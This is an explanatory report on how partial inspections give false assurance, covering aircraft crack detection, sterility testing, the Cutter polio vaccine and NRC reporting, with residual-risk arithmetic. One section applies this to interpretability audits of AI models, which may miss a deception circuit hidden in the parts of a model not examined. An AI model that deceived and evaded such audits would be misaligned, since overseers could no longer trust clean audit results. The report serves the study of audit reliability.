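# How partial inspection created false confidence in aviation, medicines and nuclear power, and what it suggests for interpretability audits of AI

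## What an inspection can show and what a clearance claims

Safety inspectors examine objects, processes or records for faults. In aviation, drug manufacture and nuclear power, they rarely examine the whole of anything, and they miss some of the faults in the parts they do examine. After a clean inspection, they can truthfully report that they found no faults, but companies, regulators and the public have often taken such reports to mean that there are none. False assurance is more confidence in safety than the inspection results justify. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence (AI), because researchers have begun to examine the internal computations of models for signs of danger, and someone will have to decide what to allow after a clean result.

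The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American power reactors, distinguishes between reporting that inspectors found no violations and stating that a plant operator complied with a requirement. Its manual chapter on writing inspection reports, *Power Reactor Inspection Reports* (2026), permits inspectors to write that they identified no findings or violations of more than minor significance. That wording leaves room for violations they did not document, perhaps because they only took samples, because the matter lay outside their expertise, or because the violation was minor. Writing that the operator "complied with" a requirement would commit the agency to a position. If a violation came to light afterwards, the NRC might have to treat the discovery as a change of position, subject to the provisions that restrict new demands on existing plants. The caution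 has a legal motive, but any inspection can leave violations undocumented for the same reasons.

### Who inspects and who clears

*Conformity assessment* (2020), a common vocabulary published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines an inspection as an examination of an object together with a judgement on whether it meets certain requirements. An audit is a process of gathering relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it meets requirements set beforehand. Certification comes later, when a body independent of the supplier decides that the evidence shows the requirements are met and issues a statement saying so.

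These definitions all refer to specified requirements, and none mentions safety. A part can meet every requirement and still fail from a cause that none of them covers. ISO/IEC also note that a statement of conformity conveys assurance but is not in itself a legal guarantee.

This report compares the three industries using two broad terms, though everyday usage in those industries is looser. Inspection includes tests and audits. A clearance is a decision that an aircraft may fly, a medicine may go on sale, a reactor may keep running or a company may deploy an AI model. Inspectors sometimes make that decision themselves, but often someone else does.

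The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) clears each new aircraft design. The manufacturer submits the design with its tests and computations, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the FAA to find, among other things, "that no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe" for its category. This finding covers every feature of the aircraft but rests on a finite number of tests. Once the aircraft is in service, mechanics and inspectors examine it at intervals, and whoever approves its return to service signs the maintenance record.

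Drug companies clear their own batches. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibilities of quality control unit* gives a unit inside the firm the authority to approve or reject drug products and their ingredients, containers and labels. Investigators from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visit the factory from time to time, and the agency then grades its compliance. In *Inspections Yield Valuable Results, Regardless of Classification*, FDA associate commissioner Michael Rogers acknowledges that the agency relies on firms to ensure that their products meet the rules.

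A working reactor already has its clearance, an operating licence, and keeps running unless the operator or the NRC stops it. The operator tests its own equipment, and NRC inspectors look at samples of the equipment and of the operator's work. The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2024) prescribes a baseline set of inspections for every operating reactor, about 33 procedures a year at each of 94 plants. The NRC considers this minimum, together with a set of performance indicators, sufficient for "reasonable assurance" of public health and safety.

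### From object to decision

An inspection involves several steps before someone signs a clearance. Inspectors examine part of an object, and their eyes or instruments detect some of the faults in that part. A person interprets the signals, the inspector reports some of the conclusions, and someone decides whether to clear the object. Information can be lost at any step, and whoever decides sees only what is left.

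An inspection is limited by its scope and its coverage. Scope is the set of fault types and system parts it was set up to examine. Coverage is the share of possible fault locations it actually examined. For an annual aircraft inspection, an appendix in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the inspector to open all necessary inspection plates, access doors and cowling, clean the aircraft, and work through a list of components, checking the skin, for example, for deterioration, distortion and insecure fittings. If the inspector does not think a plate needs to be opened, the space behind it is not covered.

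In nuclear power the sampling is explicit. An example entry in the NRC chapter on inspection reports records partial walk-downs of two cooling systems at one reactor unit, on two days in January 2019. The NRC counts its yearly baseline programme as complete if no more than 16 of roughly 3,100 procedures nationwide remain undone, a completion rate of about 99.5%. That figure can mislead because it measures how much of the plan inspectors carried out, not how much of the plants they saw.

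Aircraft engineers use nondestructive inspection (NDI) to examine parts without damaging them, for example with dye, ultrasound or electric currents. Each method can miss some defects. Liquid penetrant, a dye that seeps into cracks and makes them visible, reveals only defects that are open to the surface, and a coating or a smear of metal can hide even those. X-rays can miss a crack that lies at an unfavourable angle to the beam. AFGROW's *NDI Methods Summary*, part of a handbook on designing aircraft to tolerate damage, states that no practical flaw size is certain to be detected. It adds that, for this kind of design, the key characteristic of an inspection system is the size of the flaws it can miss in the field. This is different from the size of the smallest flaw the system has ever found.

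An inspector still has to interpret the signal an instrument gives. Eddy-current instruments, which find cracks by their effect on electric currents in the metal, also respond to the shape of the part and to small changes in the gap between probe and surface. The inspector has to decide whether a signal comes from a crack or from something harmless, such as a corner. If he wrongly attributes it to a corner, he misses the crack just as he would have if the instrument had not detected it. Factory inspections involve a similar judgement, since an investigator who sees an odd practice must decide whether it breaks a rule. Rogers describes an investigator's written observations as pointing to potential violations, on which the agency has yet to decide.

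Reports then leave out some of what inspectors find, often on purpose. NRC inspectors may omit violations they judge minor. FDA investigators may raise "discussion items" with a firm, which could become formal observations later if the firm does not correct them. The factory can still receive the best grade. Such thresholds are reasonable, since important findings would be hard to spot in a report that listed everything. But a reader who sees only the summary cannot tell a plant with no problems from one with a dozen small ones.

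The claim tends to broaden when inspection findings are turned into a decision. After an FDA inspection, the investigator proposes a grade and another office of the agency settles it. The best grade is "No Action Indicated", which the agency explains in several ways. An FDA infographic says it means that there were no objectionable observations. Rogers describes it as "generally in compliance" at the time of the inspection, and calls inspections a "snapshot in time". The FDA's *Inspections Database Frequently Asked Questions* begins with the areas that the investigators evaluated, but explains the grade as showing that the facility "is in an acceptable state of compliance". The infographic describes what an investigator found on a visit, while the last explanation describes the factory in the present tense and omits the date. A hospital buying medicines could reasonably draw different conclusions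 from each of the three explanations.

A single aviation rule contains a similar contrast. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Content, form, and disposition of records for inspections* requires whoever approves an aircraft for return to service to record the type of inspection and briefly describe its extent. After most inspections, that person also certifies that the aircraft "was determined to be in airworthy condition". After a progressive inspection, which is done in stages, they instead record what received a routine inspection and which components received a detailed one, then approve the return to service. The progressive wording is closer to the evidence, but neither entry has to include an estimate of how likely the inspection was to find a fault.

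### The risk that remains after a clean result

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) is a well-known warning in medical statistics against treating a clinical trial that finds no significant difference between treatments as proof that no difference exists. The title has become a slogan, but taken literally it goes too far. If a search would very probably have found a fault but did not, that is decent evidence that there is none. For inspections, a short calculation shows how strong that evidence is.

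Suppose inspectors receive 1,000 aircraft parts, 100 of which have a crack. The prior chance of a fault, p, is 10%. The inspectors examine 60% of the places where a crack could be, so the coverage, c, is 0.6. They find 80% of the cracks in those places. This figure is the probability of detection (POD), written d, and it depends on both the instrument's response and the inspector's reading of it. Engineers estimate it in trials on parts with known cracks.

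Of the 100 cracks, 40 lie where the inspectors don't look. They find 48 of the other 60 and miss 12, so they pass 52 cracked parts along with the 900 sound ones. A part that has passed has a 52 in 952 chance of being cracked, or about 5.5%. The inspection has cut the risk by a little less than half.

The general formula follows from the same steps. If a fault exists, the inspection finds it with probability cd and misses it with probability 1 − cd. Leaving aside false calls, which are reports of a fault where there is none, a sound part always gets a clean result. The probability of a clean result is therefore p(1 − cd) + (1 − p), which simplifies to 1 − pcd. Dividing the faulty share of the clean results by the total gives:

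chance of a fault after a clean result = p(1 − cd) / (1 − pcd)

With full coverage and the same POD, the inspectors in the example would pass 920 parts, 20 of them cracked, so the remaining risk would be about 2.2%. The table gives the result for other values, including different prior chances.

| Coverage (c) | POD (d) | Risk left if p = 1% | Risk left if p = 10% | Risk left if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
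| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7% | 7.2% | 41% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 34% |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4% | 4.3% | 29% |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.15% | 1.6% | 13% |

Better instruments cannot make up for places that nobody examines. At 60% coverage and a prior chance of 10%, even a flawless method leaves a 4.3% chance of a fault after a clean result. Repeating the same inspection cannot lower the risk below that limit either. With an imperfect method, a second look at the same 60%, with misses independent of the first, would lower the risk from 5.5% to 4.5%, while a look at the unexamined 40% would lower it to 2.2%. The prior also matters. A clean result that is reassuring for a part with a good history leaves a one-in-three chance of a fault if the part had an even chance of being cracked before the inspection.

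The calculation assumes that the fault is equally likely to lie anywhere. If it isn't, the result can be too high or too low. Inspectors who pick the riskiest places do better than their coverage suggests. The NRC uses risk estimates to set how often inspectors look at each area, how many samples they take and which equipment they choose. If the examined 60% of places held 90% of the risk, the 5.5% in the example would fall to 3.0%. But faults may be more likely in places that are hard to reach and therefore hard to inspect. If the examined 60% held only 30% of the risk, the figure would be 7.8%. The formula also covers only one kind of fault at one moment. If the method cannot detect a kind of fault, d is zero and a clean result does not change the probability that the fault is present. Nor does the calculation cover a crack that starts the day after the inspection.

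It also assumes that someone knows c and d. Overestimating either always makes the remaining risk look smaller than it is. Suppose the people deciding on the parts believe that coverage is 0.9 and POD is 0.95, when the true values are 0.6 and 0.8. They will have false assurance, because they will put the remaining risk at 1.6% when it is 5.5%.

The error is proportionally largest for inspections with a very good reputation. A clean result multiplies the odds of a fault by 1 − cd, so when cd is close to one, a small mistake in estimating it changes the remaining odds by a large factor. Someone who believes that an inspection catches 99% of all faults, when it catches 90%, understates the remaining risk about tenfold.

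### Why the comparison extends to AI

An interpretability audit examines an AI model's internal computations to find out whether it has dangerous goals, knowledge or behaviour. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), the claim in a safety argument based on such an audit is that no dangerous reasoning is going on anywhere inside the model, which is as broad as the FAA's claim. The audit itself covers much less. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) imagine auditors who examine 30% of a model's computations and find no deception circuit, meaning a group of connected components that together produce deception. Such a circuit could still be in the other 70%. If the prior chance that one existed was 10%, the formula gives a remaining chance of 7.2%, even if the auditors' tools never miss a circuit in the part they examine. Barez and colleagues advise auditors to report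 that they found no such circuit within the part they examined, which is close to the NRC's rule for its inspectors. They also mark the 30% as an assumption, because it depends on someone being able to measure how much of a model has been examined.

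## Testing a few units and passing the whole batch

An injection must be free of living microorganisms, but a laboratory cannot check a vial for them without using up its contents. Manufacturers therefore test a small sample of each batch and sell the rest untested.

### The sterility test and its arithmetic

American manufacturers follow *Sterility Tests*, a chapter of the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), the country's official book of quality standards for medicines. Analysts take units from the batch and, where the product allows, filter the contents through a membrane with pores no wider than 0.45 micrometres, which traps bacteria and fungi. If the product contains something that would stop microbes growing, such as an antibiotic, they rinse it off the membrane. They put half the membrane in a broth meant mainly for bacteria that live without oxygen, and the other half in a broth for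 fungi and oxygen-using bacteria. After at least 14 days they look for growth. If they see none, the product passes the test and the manufacturer can release the batch.

If anything grows during the sterility test, the batch fails unless the laboratory can clearly show that the test was invalid for a reason unrelated to the product. In that case, analysts repeat the test on the same number of units, and the batch passes if nothing grows. This gives the manufacturer some protection against wrongly failing a batch, but laboratories don't retest batches that pass the first time.

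Suppose that a share p of the units in a large batch is contaminated, and that analysts pick n units at random. Each unit they pick is clean with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them are clean, and the batch passes, is:

chance of passing = (1 − p)^n

For a large batch, n is usually 20. The table shows the chance of catching the contamination with that sample, and how many units analysts would need to test for a 95% chance.

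| Share of units contaminated | Chance of passing with 20 units | Units needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |
| 0.0001% | 99.998% | about 3 million |

If ten vials in a batch of 10,000 are contaminated, a test of 20 vials will nearly always pass the batch, and usually all ten will go out to hospitals. Prince, in *USP Sterility Test*, an article on a testing laboratory's website, calculates that testing 40 units instead of 20 raises the chance of catching a 0.1% contamination rate only from 2.0% to 3.9%. Batch size hardly affects these odds, as long as the batch is much larger than the sample.

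The last column comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for n, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is almost exactly −3, and for small p the denominator is close to −p, so n is roughly 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three and mostly use it in reverse. If n randomly chosen units are all clean, one can be 95% confident that the contaminated share is no more than about 3/n, since a batch with a larger share would have failed at least 95% of the time. For 20 clean units the limit is 15%, or 13.9% by the exact formula. So at 95% confidence, a pass on 20 vials does not rule out a batch with one vial in ten contaminated.

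The formula for the risk left after a clean inspection also shows that a pass is decent evidence against widespread contamination but almost none against slight contamination. If one batch in ten has contamination in 0.1% of its units and the other nine are sterile, a pass lowers the chance that a batch is contaminated from 10% to 9.8%. If the contaminated batches instead had contamination in 10% of their units, a pass would lower that chance to 1.3%.

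All these figures assume that analysts detect every contaminated unit they open. BioPharm International's *Addressing Limitations of Sterility Testing* (2022) points out that even testing an entire batch would not prove it sterile, because some microorganisms may not grow in the conditions provided. For each new product, USP has analysts add no more than 100 living cells of a known species and check whether it grows within five days. They do this for six species. Growth shows that the product does not suppress those species, but not how often the test would find a single damaged cell of another species. If analysts detect a contaminated unit with probability d, the chance of passing becomes (1 − pd)^n. If d is 0.5, a batch with 10% of its units contaminated passes 36% of the time instead of 12%.

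Some contaminants will not grow in the broths. Viruses multiply only inside living cells, so companies that make vaccines from killed viruses need another way to check whether any of the virus survived.

### Live virus in the Cutter vaccine

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, the first licensed in the United States, contained killed virus of three types. Manufacturers grew each type in monkey kidney tissue, filtered the fluid and warmed it with formaldehyde until the virus could no longer infect anyone but still provoked immunity. They then tested samples on fresh tissue cultures, which live virus would visibly damage, and injected monkeys with the vaccine to see whether it infected them.

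Cornfield, Halperin and Moore, statisticians at the US National Institutes of Health, worked out the arithmetic of such tests in *Some Statistical Aspects of Safety Testing the Salk Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1956). If a vaccine contains m live particles per millilitre and the laboratory tests v millilitres, the chance of a clean result is e^(−mv), the liquid equivalent of (1 − p)^n. If each lot contains five live particles per litre and the laboratory tests 500 millilitres of it, 8% of lots pass. The formula assumes that the particles are spread evenly and that one is enough to give a positive result.

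Salk relied less on these tests than on the formaldehyde. During the first two or three days of treatment, laboratories could measure how much infectious virus was left, and on a logarithmic scale the amount fell along a straight line. After that there was too little to measure, so Salk extended the line. In an example Cornfield and colleagues adapted from his work, extending the line gives one infectious dose per 125 million millilitres after six days. Salk wrote that if the treatment lasted three times as long as the virus took to fall to the measurable limit, "the margin of safety which guarantees absolute safety has been assured".

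The curve would be a straight line if formaldehyde could reach every virus particle equally well. If tissue debris shielded a tiny fraction of them, the early measurements would look the same, but the curve would then flatten out. In one such case that Cornfield and colleagues modelled, the vaccine would still contain one infectious dose in every 50 millilitres however long the treatment lasted. They also examined records from one manufacturer, where 12 of 104 vaccine components had tested positive for live virus after treatment should have killed it. On average, the early curves of those 12 bent about as much as the curves of 17 components that had passed, so a manufacturer could not use the early part of the curve to identify a dangerous vaccine.

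Signs of trouble appeared before the vaccine was licensed. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) recounts that two of the first six experimental lots tested by its laboratory in early 1954 contained live virus, and that two more failed the manufacturers' own tests. After ten later batches tested clean, a committee advising on the field trial supported going ahead on the grounds that practicable laboratory procedures could no longer measure any infectivity that might remain, although this described the limits of the tests.

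On 12 April 1955, the day the successful results of the polio vaccine trial came out, the government licensed six manufacturers. It released 13 lots within a day, four of them from Cutter Laboratories in Berkeley, California. The government laboratory had run sterility tests on every lot submitted, but these could not detect poliovirus. It had completed its own tissue-culture tests on only about half of the released lots, and monkey tests on six. For most lots, it based its decision on the manufacturer's written records.

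Those records described only the lots that a manufacturer wanted to sell and left out the ones it had discarded during production. Suppose that every lot from a factory contains one live particle per litre. A one-litre test will find nothing in 37% of the lots, and the factory will sell those. They hold just as much virus as the lots it throws away, so the testing has not made the vaccine any safer. The only evidence of a problem is the large number of failed lots, which the officials who cleared the vaccine did not see.

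Cornfield and colleagues proposed releasing a lot only if it belonged to an unbroken run of lots that tested clean. If a manufacturer tested 5,000 millilitres from each lot, it would need 12 clean lots in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than five millilitres in 100,000 contained live virus. The tests would cover 60,000 millilitres in total, and the rule of three gives the same limit, since 3/60,000 is five in 100,000.

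Reports of paralysed children arrived on 25 and 26 April, and Cutter recalled its vaccine on the 27th. About 400,000 children had received it. Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, counted 204 cases of polio linked to the vaccine, of which 158 were paralytic and 11 fatal. Only 79 of the 204 patients had been vaccinated, and the others were relatives of vaccinated children or people in their communities. In *The Cutter Incident* (1963), Nathanson and Langmuir put the total at more than 250.

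The contamination varied greatly between lots. Two of the lots used in school clinics accounted for 67 cases among 44,000 inoculations, or 152 per 100,000. None of the other school lots had more than 15 cases per 100,000, and two had none. A good result for one lot was therefore poor evidence about the next, even when both came from the same factory in the same months.

After the recall, laboratories retested 16 of Cutter's 17 lots. They tested a little less than six litres of vaccine in total in tissue culture and injected several hundred monkeys, some of them treated with cortisone to make them more susceptible. They found live virus in all six lots that epidemiologists had linked to an excess of polio, and in two others. Six litres across 16 lots was far less than the rules required by 1956, so a small sample was probably not the only reason the original tests had missed the virus.

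A rough calculation supports this. In *Companies, Courts, and Cutter Case*, the physician Offit estimates that the vaccine gave 70,000 people mild polio. If only a tenth of them caught it directly from an injection, nearly 2% of the doses contained live virus. A test of 500 millilitres that could detect a single particle would have missed that much virus only about once in 6,000 tries. The tests were much less sensitive than that, the virus was unevenly spread, or both. The Public Health Service admitted that it did not know how long a tissue culture had to be watched before a reading was definitive. Cornfield and colleagues discuss another suggestion, though they knew of no evidence for or against it. Formaldehyde may have hardened a protein coating around some of the virus, which would have kept it from infecting cells in a dish. Enzymes in a child's body would then have removed the coating.

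According to TIME's *Medicine* column, the government's final report found no exact reason for the live virus, but blamed "fundamental weaknesses" in the government's own safety tests for letting it through. In *The Cutter Incident*, a review of Offit's history, the vaccine researcher Treanor (2006) notes that Cutter had released only lots that passed the recommended tests. A jury found that the company had not been negligent, but still held it liable because it had implicitly promised a safe vaccine, a promise the tests had never been able to support.

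Epidemiologists also suspected one lot from another manufacturer, Wyeth. Langmuir and colleagues strongly suspected that the pattern of cases was not a coincidence, but repeated tests by several laboratories found no virus in the lot.

Even a good test can fail if the sample comes from the wrong place. In 1972, patients at the Devonport section of Plymouth General Hospital in England died after receiving infusions of contaminated dextrose solution. An official inquiry under the barrister Cecil Clothier found that air trapped in the manufacturer's steriliser had kept the lower part of the load from getting hot enough. The formula for passing a batch assumes that every bottle is equally likely to be picked. A sample of any size would miss the underheated bottles if it came only from the upper shelves of such a load.

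### Certifying the process

In its 1955 report, the Public Health Service concluded that manufacturers of demanding products should depend mainly on tests made during production, and that a final test could not replace them. Drug regulation has since moved in the same direction. But the Cutter vaccine is a reason for caution, because Salk had trusted the process too. Cornfield and colleagues thought it hazardous to rely on either the process or the final test alone. To rely mainly on the process, manufacturers need much better evidence about it than an extrapolation beyond the measurements.

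USP's *Sterilization and Sterility Assurance of Compendial Articles* describes how engineers show that a steam steriliser works. They first confirm that the controls and sensors are properly designed and calibrated. They then run the chamber empty and map its temperature, which at 121 °C should typically vary by no more than 1 °C either way. Next they load it fully, with temperature probes inside some articles and heat-resistant bacterial spores in others. The spores are planted faults, and engineers check whether any survive the cycle. They document the results, monitor the steriliser in routine use and requalify it as needed.

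Engineers also use the spores to calculate what fraction of microbes a cycle kills. If steam at 121 °C kills 90% of the surviving spores every 1.5 minutes, a 12-minute cycle cuts their number tenfold eight times. For a product that started with 100 equally resistant microbes, the expected number of survivors is 100 × 10⁻⁸, or one in a million. Manufacturers call this figure the sterility assurance level, and it matches the accepted target for injections sterilised in their final containers.

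Nobody can confirm such a figure by testing the product, since that would take about three million clean units. Engineers extrapolate instead, much as Salk did. They measure how fast microbes die while there are enough left to count, and assume that the rest die at the same rate. USP requires a margin for error that Salk's line lacked. The spores must be more resistant than the microbes that naturally occur in the product, and the calculation treats the natural ones as if they were as resistant as the spores. For products that can stand the heat, manufacturers often aim for 12 tenfold reductions instead of eight. These margins protect patients against unusually hardy microbes but give little protection if steam never reaches part of the load, so the probes and spores have to be in the places that are hardest to heat.

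Once a manufacturer has fully validated a process of this kind, European rules allow parametric release. The manufacturer can then clear each batch using its sterilisation records, including measurements such as temperature and time, without testing the finished product for sterility. For a heat-sterilised product, these records are better evidence than the sterility test because probes and controls respond to conditions that affect the whole load, while the test covers 20 units and would miss most of the failures that matter.

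Many products, however, cannot go through a steriliser. Heat or radiation would destroy the large molecules in most biological drugs, so manufacturers sterilise the ingredients and containers separately, usually by passing the drug itself through a fine filter, and combine them in a very clean room. No later step kills whatever gets in, and BioPharm International names the staff as the leading source of contamination. Manufacturers rehearse the process by filling containers with a sterile nutrient broth in place of the drug and checking for growth. If 3,000 containers stay clear, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.1% on the contamination rate, which is a thousand times the target for heat-sterilised injections. The result also applies only to conditions like those of the rehearsal. USP adds that neither these rehearsals nor routine monitoring of the room has been shown to correlate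 directly with contamination in finished products.

According to the current USP, passing the final sterility test means only that analysts found no contaminating microbes in the units they opened, under the conditions of the test. The European Pharmacopoeia has nearly the same wording. USP also states that the test is not designed to ensure by itself that a batch is sterile, and it defines a batch as sterile when the chance that any given unit is contaminated is acceptably remote. Yet a clean result is still officially described as complying with the test for sterility, which a reader who has not seen the explanation could easily take to mean that the batch is sterile.

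USP keeps the test because no known method can check every unit without destroying it, and manufacturers cannot feasibly test many more units. The test can also detect severe failures, even if the process records show no problem. If one unit in ten is contaminated, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one contaminated unit. This is most useful for products assembled in clean rooms, where the evidence about the process is weakest.

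Validation also has a sampling problem, because engineers examine a few cycles and manufacturers then rely on the result for thousands. Raw materials may later carry more microbes, or hardier ones, so USP tells manufacturers who tailor a cycle to the product's natural microbes to keep checking for such changes. A container may leak after leaving the steriliser, or someone may change the process without realising that the change matters. Treanor lists several causes of the Cutter outbreak, including a poorly understood killing step and insensitive tests, but says the least predictable was manufacturing staff's switch to glass filters before the formaldehyde treatment, which had seemed trivial. According to Offit, poor filtration left cell debris in the vaccine, and the debris shielded the virus from the formaldehyde.

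## Faults that inspectors looked at and missed

Airline inspectors, unlike laboratories testing vials for sterility, can examine the whole surface of an engine part, put it back into service and examine it again years later. When they examine the whole surface, the risk left after a clean result depends on the probability of detection (POD). In the 1970s, the US Air Force measured POD on real aircraft structures and found that it was far lower than the Air Force had assumed in its maintenance plans.

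### Measuring the probability of detection

To measure probability of detection (POD), engineers have inspectors use their usual equipment to examine specimens, some with cracks of known length and some without. They score each crack as a hit or a miss. AFGROW's *Design of NDI Capability Demonstrations* advises making the trial as much like the real job as possible. For example, notches cut with an electric spark are poor substitutes for real fatigue cracks when inspectors search a surface with eddy currents. If the result is to apply to a whole workshop, engineers should pick inspectors at random, in proportion to how many of the inspections each one does.

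Longer cracks are usually easier to find, so engineers fit a curve of POD against crack length. Working for the Air Force at the University of Dayton, Berens and Hovey (1981), in *Evaluation of NDE Reliability Characterization*, compared seven possible formulas and settled on one in which the logarithm of the odds of detection rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the length, a:

POD(a) = e^(α + β ln a) / (1 + e^(α + β ln a))

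The trial data determine α and β, which set the position and steepness of the curve. The curve reaches 90% at a crack length called a90. A different set of cracks would have given a slightly different curve, so engineers also draw a lower curve at the 95% confidence level to allow for this uncertainty. The lower curve reaches 90% at a length called a90/95. Engineers can be 95% confident that inspectors find at least 90% of cracks of that size.

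A simpler kind of trial uses cracks of a single length. If inspectors find 29 out of 29, engineers can claim a POD of at least 90% with 95% confidence. The arithmetic is the same as for the sterility test. If the true POD were only 90%, the chance of finding all 29 would be 0.9^29, or about 4.7%. With 28 cracks it would be 5.2%, which is above the 5% limit, so 28 out of 28 is not enough. If the inspectors miss one crack, they need to find 45 out of 46.

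The 29-crack trial is hard to pass. Inspectors with a true probability of detection (POD) of 95% would find all 29 cracks only 23% of the time. But a company could repeat the trial until its inspectors passed. Inspectors with a true POD of 90% would have a 21% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, so anyone who relies on a pass needs to know how many attempts it took.

Small trials support only very weak claims, even when the inspectors do well. Berens and Hovey describe a trial on aluminium plates in which inspectors found every crack longer than 3.6 mm. Engineers grouped the cracks by length, and one group, at around 6 mm, contained a single crack. Finding that one crack shows, with 95% confidence, only that the probability of detecting cracks of that length is at least 5%.

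AFGROW's *NDI Capability Evaluation for Cracks* acknowledges that nobody is really interested in a crack length that inspectors miss one time in ten. The Air Force settled on a 90% probability of detection (POD) with 95% confidence because higher figures would have required much larger trials. To show a POD of 99% at the same confidence, inspectors would have to find every crack in a trial of 299.

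The 29 cracks also have to be different cracks. Suppose that 60% of cracks of a certain length are obvious to everybody and the other 40% are practically invisible, perhaps because they are tightly closed. The POD for that length is 60%. If engineers pick one crack and have 29 inspectors look for it, there is a 60% chance that all 29 will find it, which would look like proof of a POD above 90%. With 29 different cracks, the chance of a perfect score would be less than one in a million. Repeated inspections of one crack only show how reliably people find that crack.

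### Have Cracks, Will Travel

The Air Force study known as "Have Cracks, Will Travel" tested ordinary inspectors at their own workplaces, using their standard equipment. Staff of the aircraft maker Lockheed-Georgia took sections of retired aircraft and other cracked specimens around the country for them to examine. Forney (2006), in *Nondestructive Evaluation Technology Initiatives Program II (NTIP II)*, a history of the Air Force's inspection research, says the study lasted two years and covered five maintenance depots and 15 air bases, with results published in 1978. After the inspections, the researchers broke up the structures to confirm the location and length of the cracks.

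The data cover about 22,000 inspections of 174 cracks. Inspectors used two or three methods on each crack, and as many as 107 inspectors examined the same crack. Berens and Hovey later divided the results into 13 sets by method and type of structure, and chose three as typical. The table shows detection rates calculated from their curves for two of these three, both for an aircraft wing structure.

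| Crack length | Found with eddy currents | Found with ultrasound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 15% | 7% |
| 5 mm | 46% | 27% |
| 10 mm | 73% | 56% |
| 12.7 mm (half an inch) | 81% | 66% |
| 20 mm | 90% | 82% |
| 25.4 mm (one inch) | 93% | 87% |

Inspectors using ultrasound missed even inch-long cracks about one time in eight. According to Forney, the smallest flaws that inspectors found half the time were generally up to ten times too large.

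The Air Force scheduled inspections by assuming that the last one had missed a crack of a certain length and calculating how long that crack would take to become dangerous. If inspectors missed a longer crack, it could become dangerous sooner than planned. For depot inspections away from holes and cutouts, AFGROW gives the assumed length as half an inch. The table suggests that inspectors found only 81% or 66% of cracks that long, and these are best estimates with no allowance for uncertainty. The comparison is rough because at least some of the wing cracks grew from fastener holes. Berens and Hovey (1984) explain in *Flaw Detection Reliability Criteria* that the assumed lengths came from a broad assessment of pre-1974 inspection, and call them "only vaguely related" to what inspectors could do.

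The study also showed that length only partly determines how easy a crack is to find. About 60 inspectors looked for each crack in the wing structure with eddy currents, and they found some cracks far more often than others of almost the same length. Berens and Hovey used this variation to simulate POD trials on a computer. When they repeated a trial with different random cracks and inspectors, a90/95 varied so much that they thought it had limited practical use as a summary of an inspection method.

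Nor does a90/95 give the chance that a dangerous crack remains after an inspection, which also depends on how many long cracks there were to begin with. If f(x) describes how crack lengths are distributed before the inspection, the chance that a part has a crack longer than a and that inspectors miss it is:

H(a) = ∫ from a to ∞ of [1 − POD(x)] f(x) dx

Berens and Hovey used the eddy-current curve in the table to calculate the chance that an inspection would leave a crack longer than 25 mm in place. The chance was 2% if half the cracks were longer than 25.4 mm, but practically zero if half were longer than 12.7 mm, even though the inspection was the same.

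The Air Force has since replaced its old assumptions. AFLCMC's *In-Service Inspection Crack Size Assumptions for Metallic Structures* (2018) lists values that a group of specialists agreed on, based on trials and experience. For an inspector moving an eddy-current probe by hand over flat aluminium, a90/95 is a quarter of an inch. On a surface with a radius of curvature under an inch, it is half an inch. These values apply only if trained inspectors can see the spot without a mirror and reach it easily, and if the area to search with a small probe is no more than four square inches.

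The Air Force also ran a follow-up study at two engine depots. By 1984 it had found a smaller shortfall than for airframes, which Forney attributes mainly to the more controlled conditions for inspecting engine parts. The gap between assumed and measured performance was largest for fluorescent penetrant inspection, which an airline relied on to check the fan disk of a DC-10.

### The crack in flight 232's fan disk

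On 19 July 1989, United Airlines flight 232 was flying from Denver to Chicago with 296 people on board when the titanium disk that held the large fan blades at the front of its tail engine burst. The debris disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The pilots, helped by an off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger, could steer only by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the failure, but the right wing dropped just before touchdown and the aircraft broke up and burned. The crash killed 111 people that day, and another passenger died of his injuries a month later.

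The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, traced the failure to a small defect from the manufacture of the titanium. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), General Electric inspected the disk with ultrasound and an acid etch in 1971, before machining it to its final shape. The ultrasound could have revealed the defect only if it contained cracks or voids, and the etch could not reveal a defect below the surface. Machining then removed about 0.15 inches of metal from the wall of the disk's central hole and probably opened a small cavity there, from which a fatigue crack began to grow. The NTSB concluded that etching the finished disk would have revealed the flaw.

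Over the next 17 years, inspectors examined the disk with fluorescent penetrant six times, in 1972, 1973, 1976, 1978, 1982 and early 1988. United did five of the inspections and General Electric did one. The penetrant is a fluorescent oil that seeps into cracks. The inspector removes the excess from the surface, then applies a powder that draws the remaining oil back out of any cracks, which should then glow under ultraviolet light. Each time, the inspector reported no cracks and accepted the disk.

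The disk flew another 760 flights after its last inspection. General Electric's crack-growth calculations implied that the crack was almost half an inch long at that inspection. This agreed with a discoloured patch on the broken surface, slightly less than half an inch long, which the NTSB thought the inspection process had left. At that length, the crack was about five times as long as the shortest crack that a well-trained inspector can reliably find with this method in good conditions, which AFGROW puts at 0.075 to 0.1 inches.

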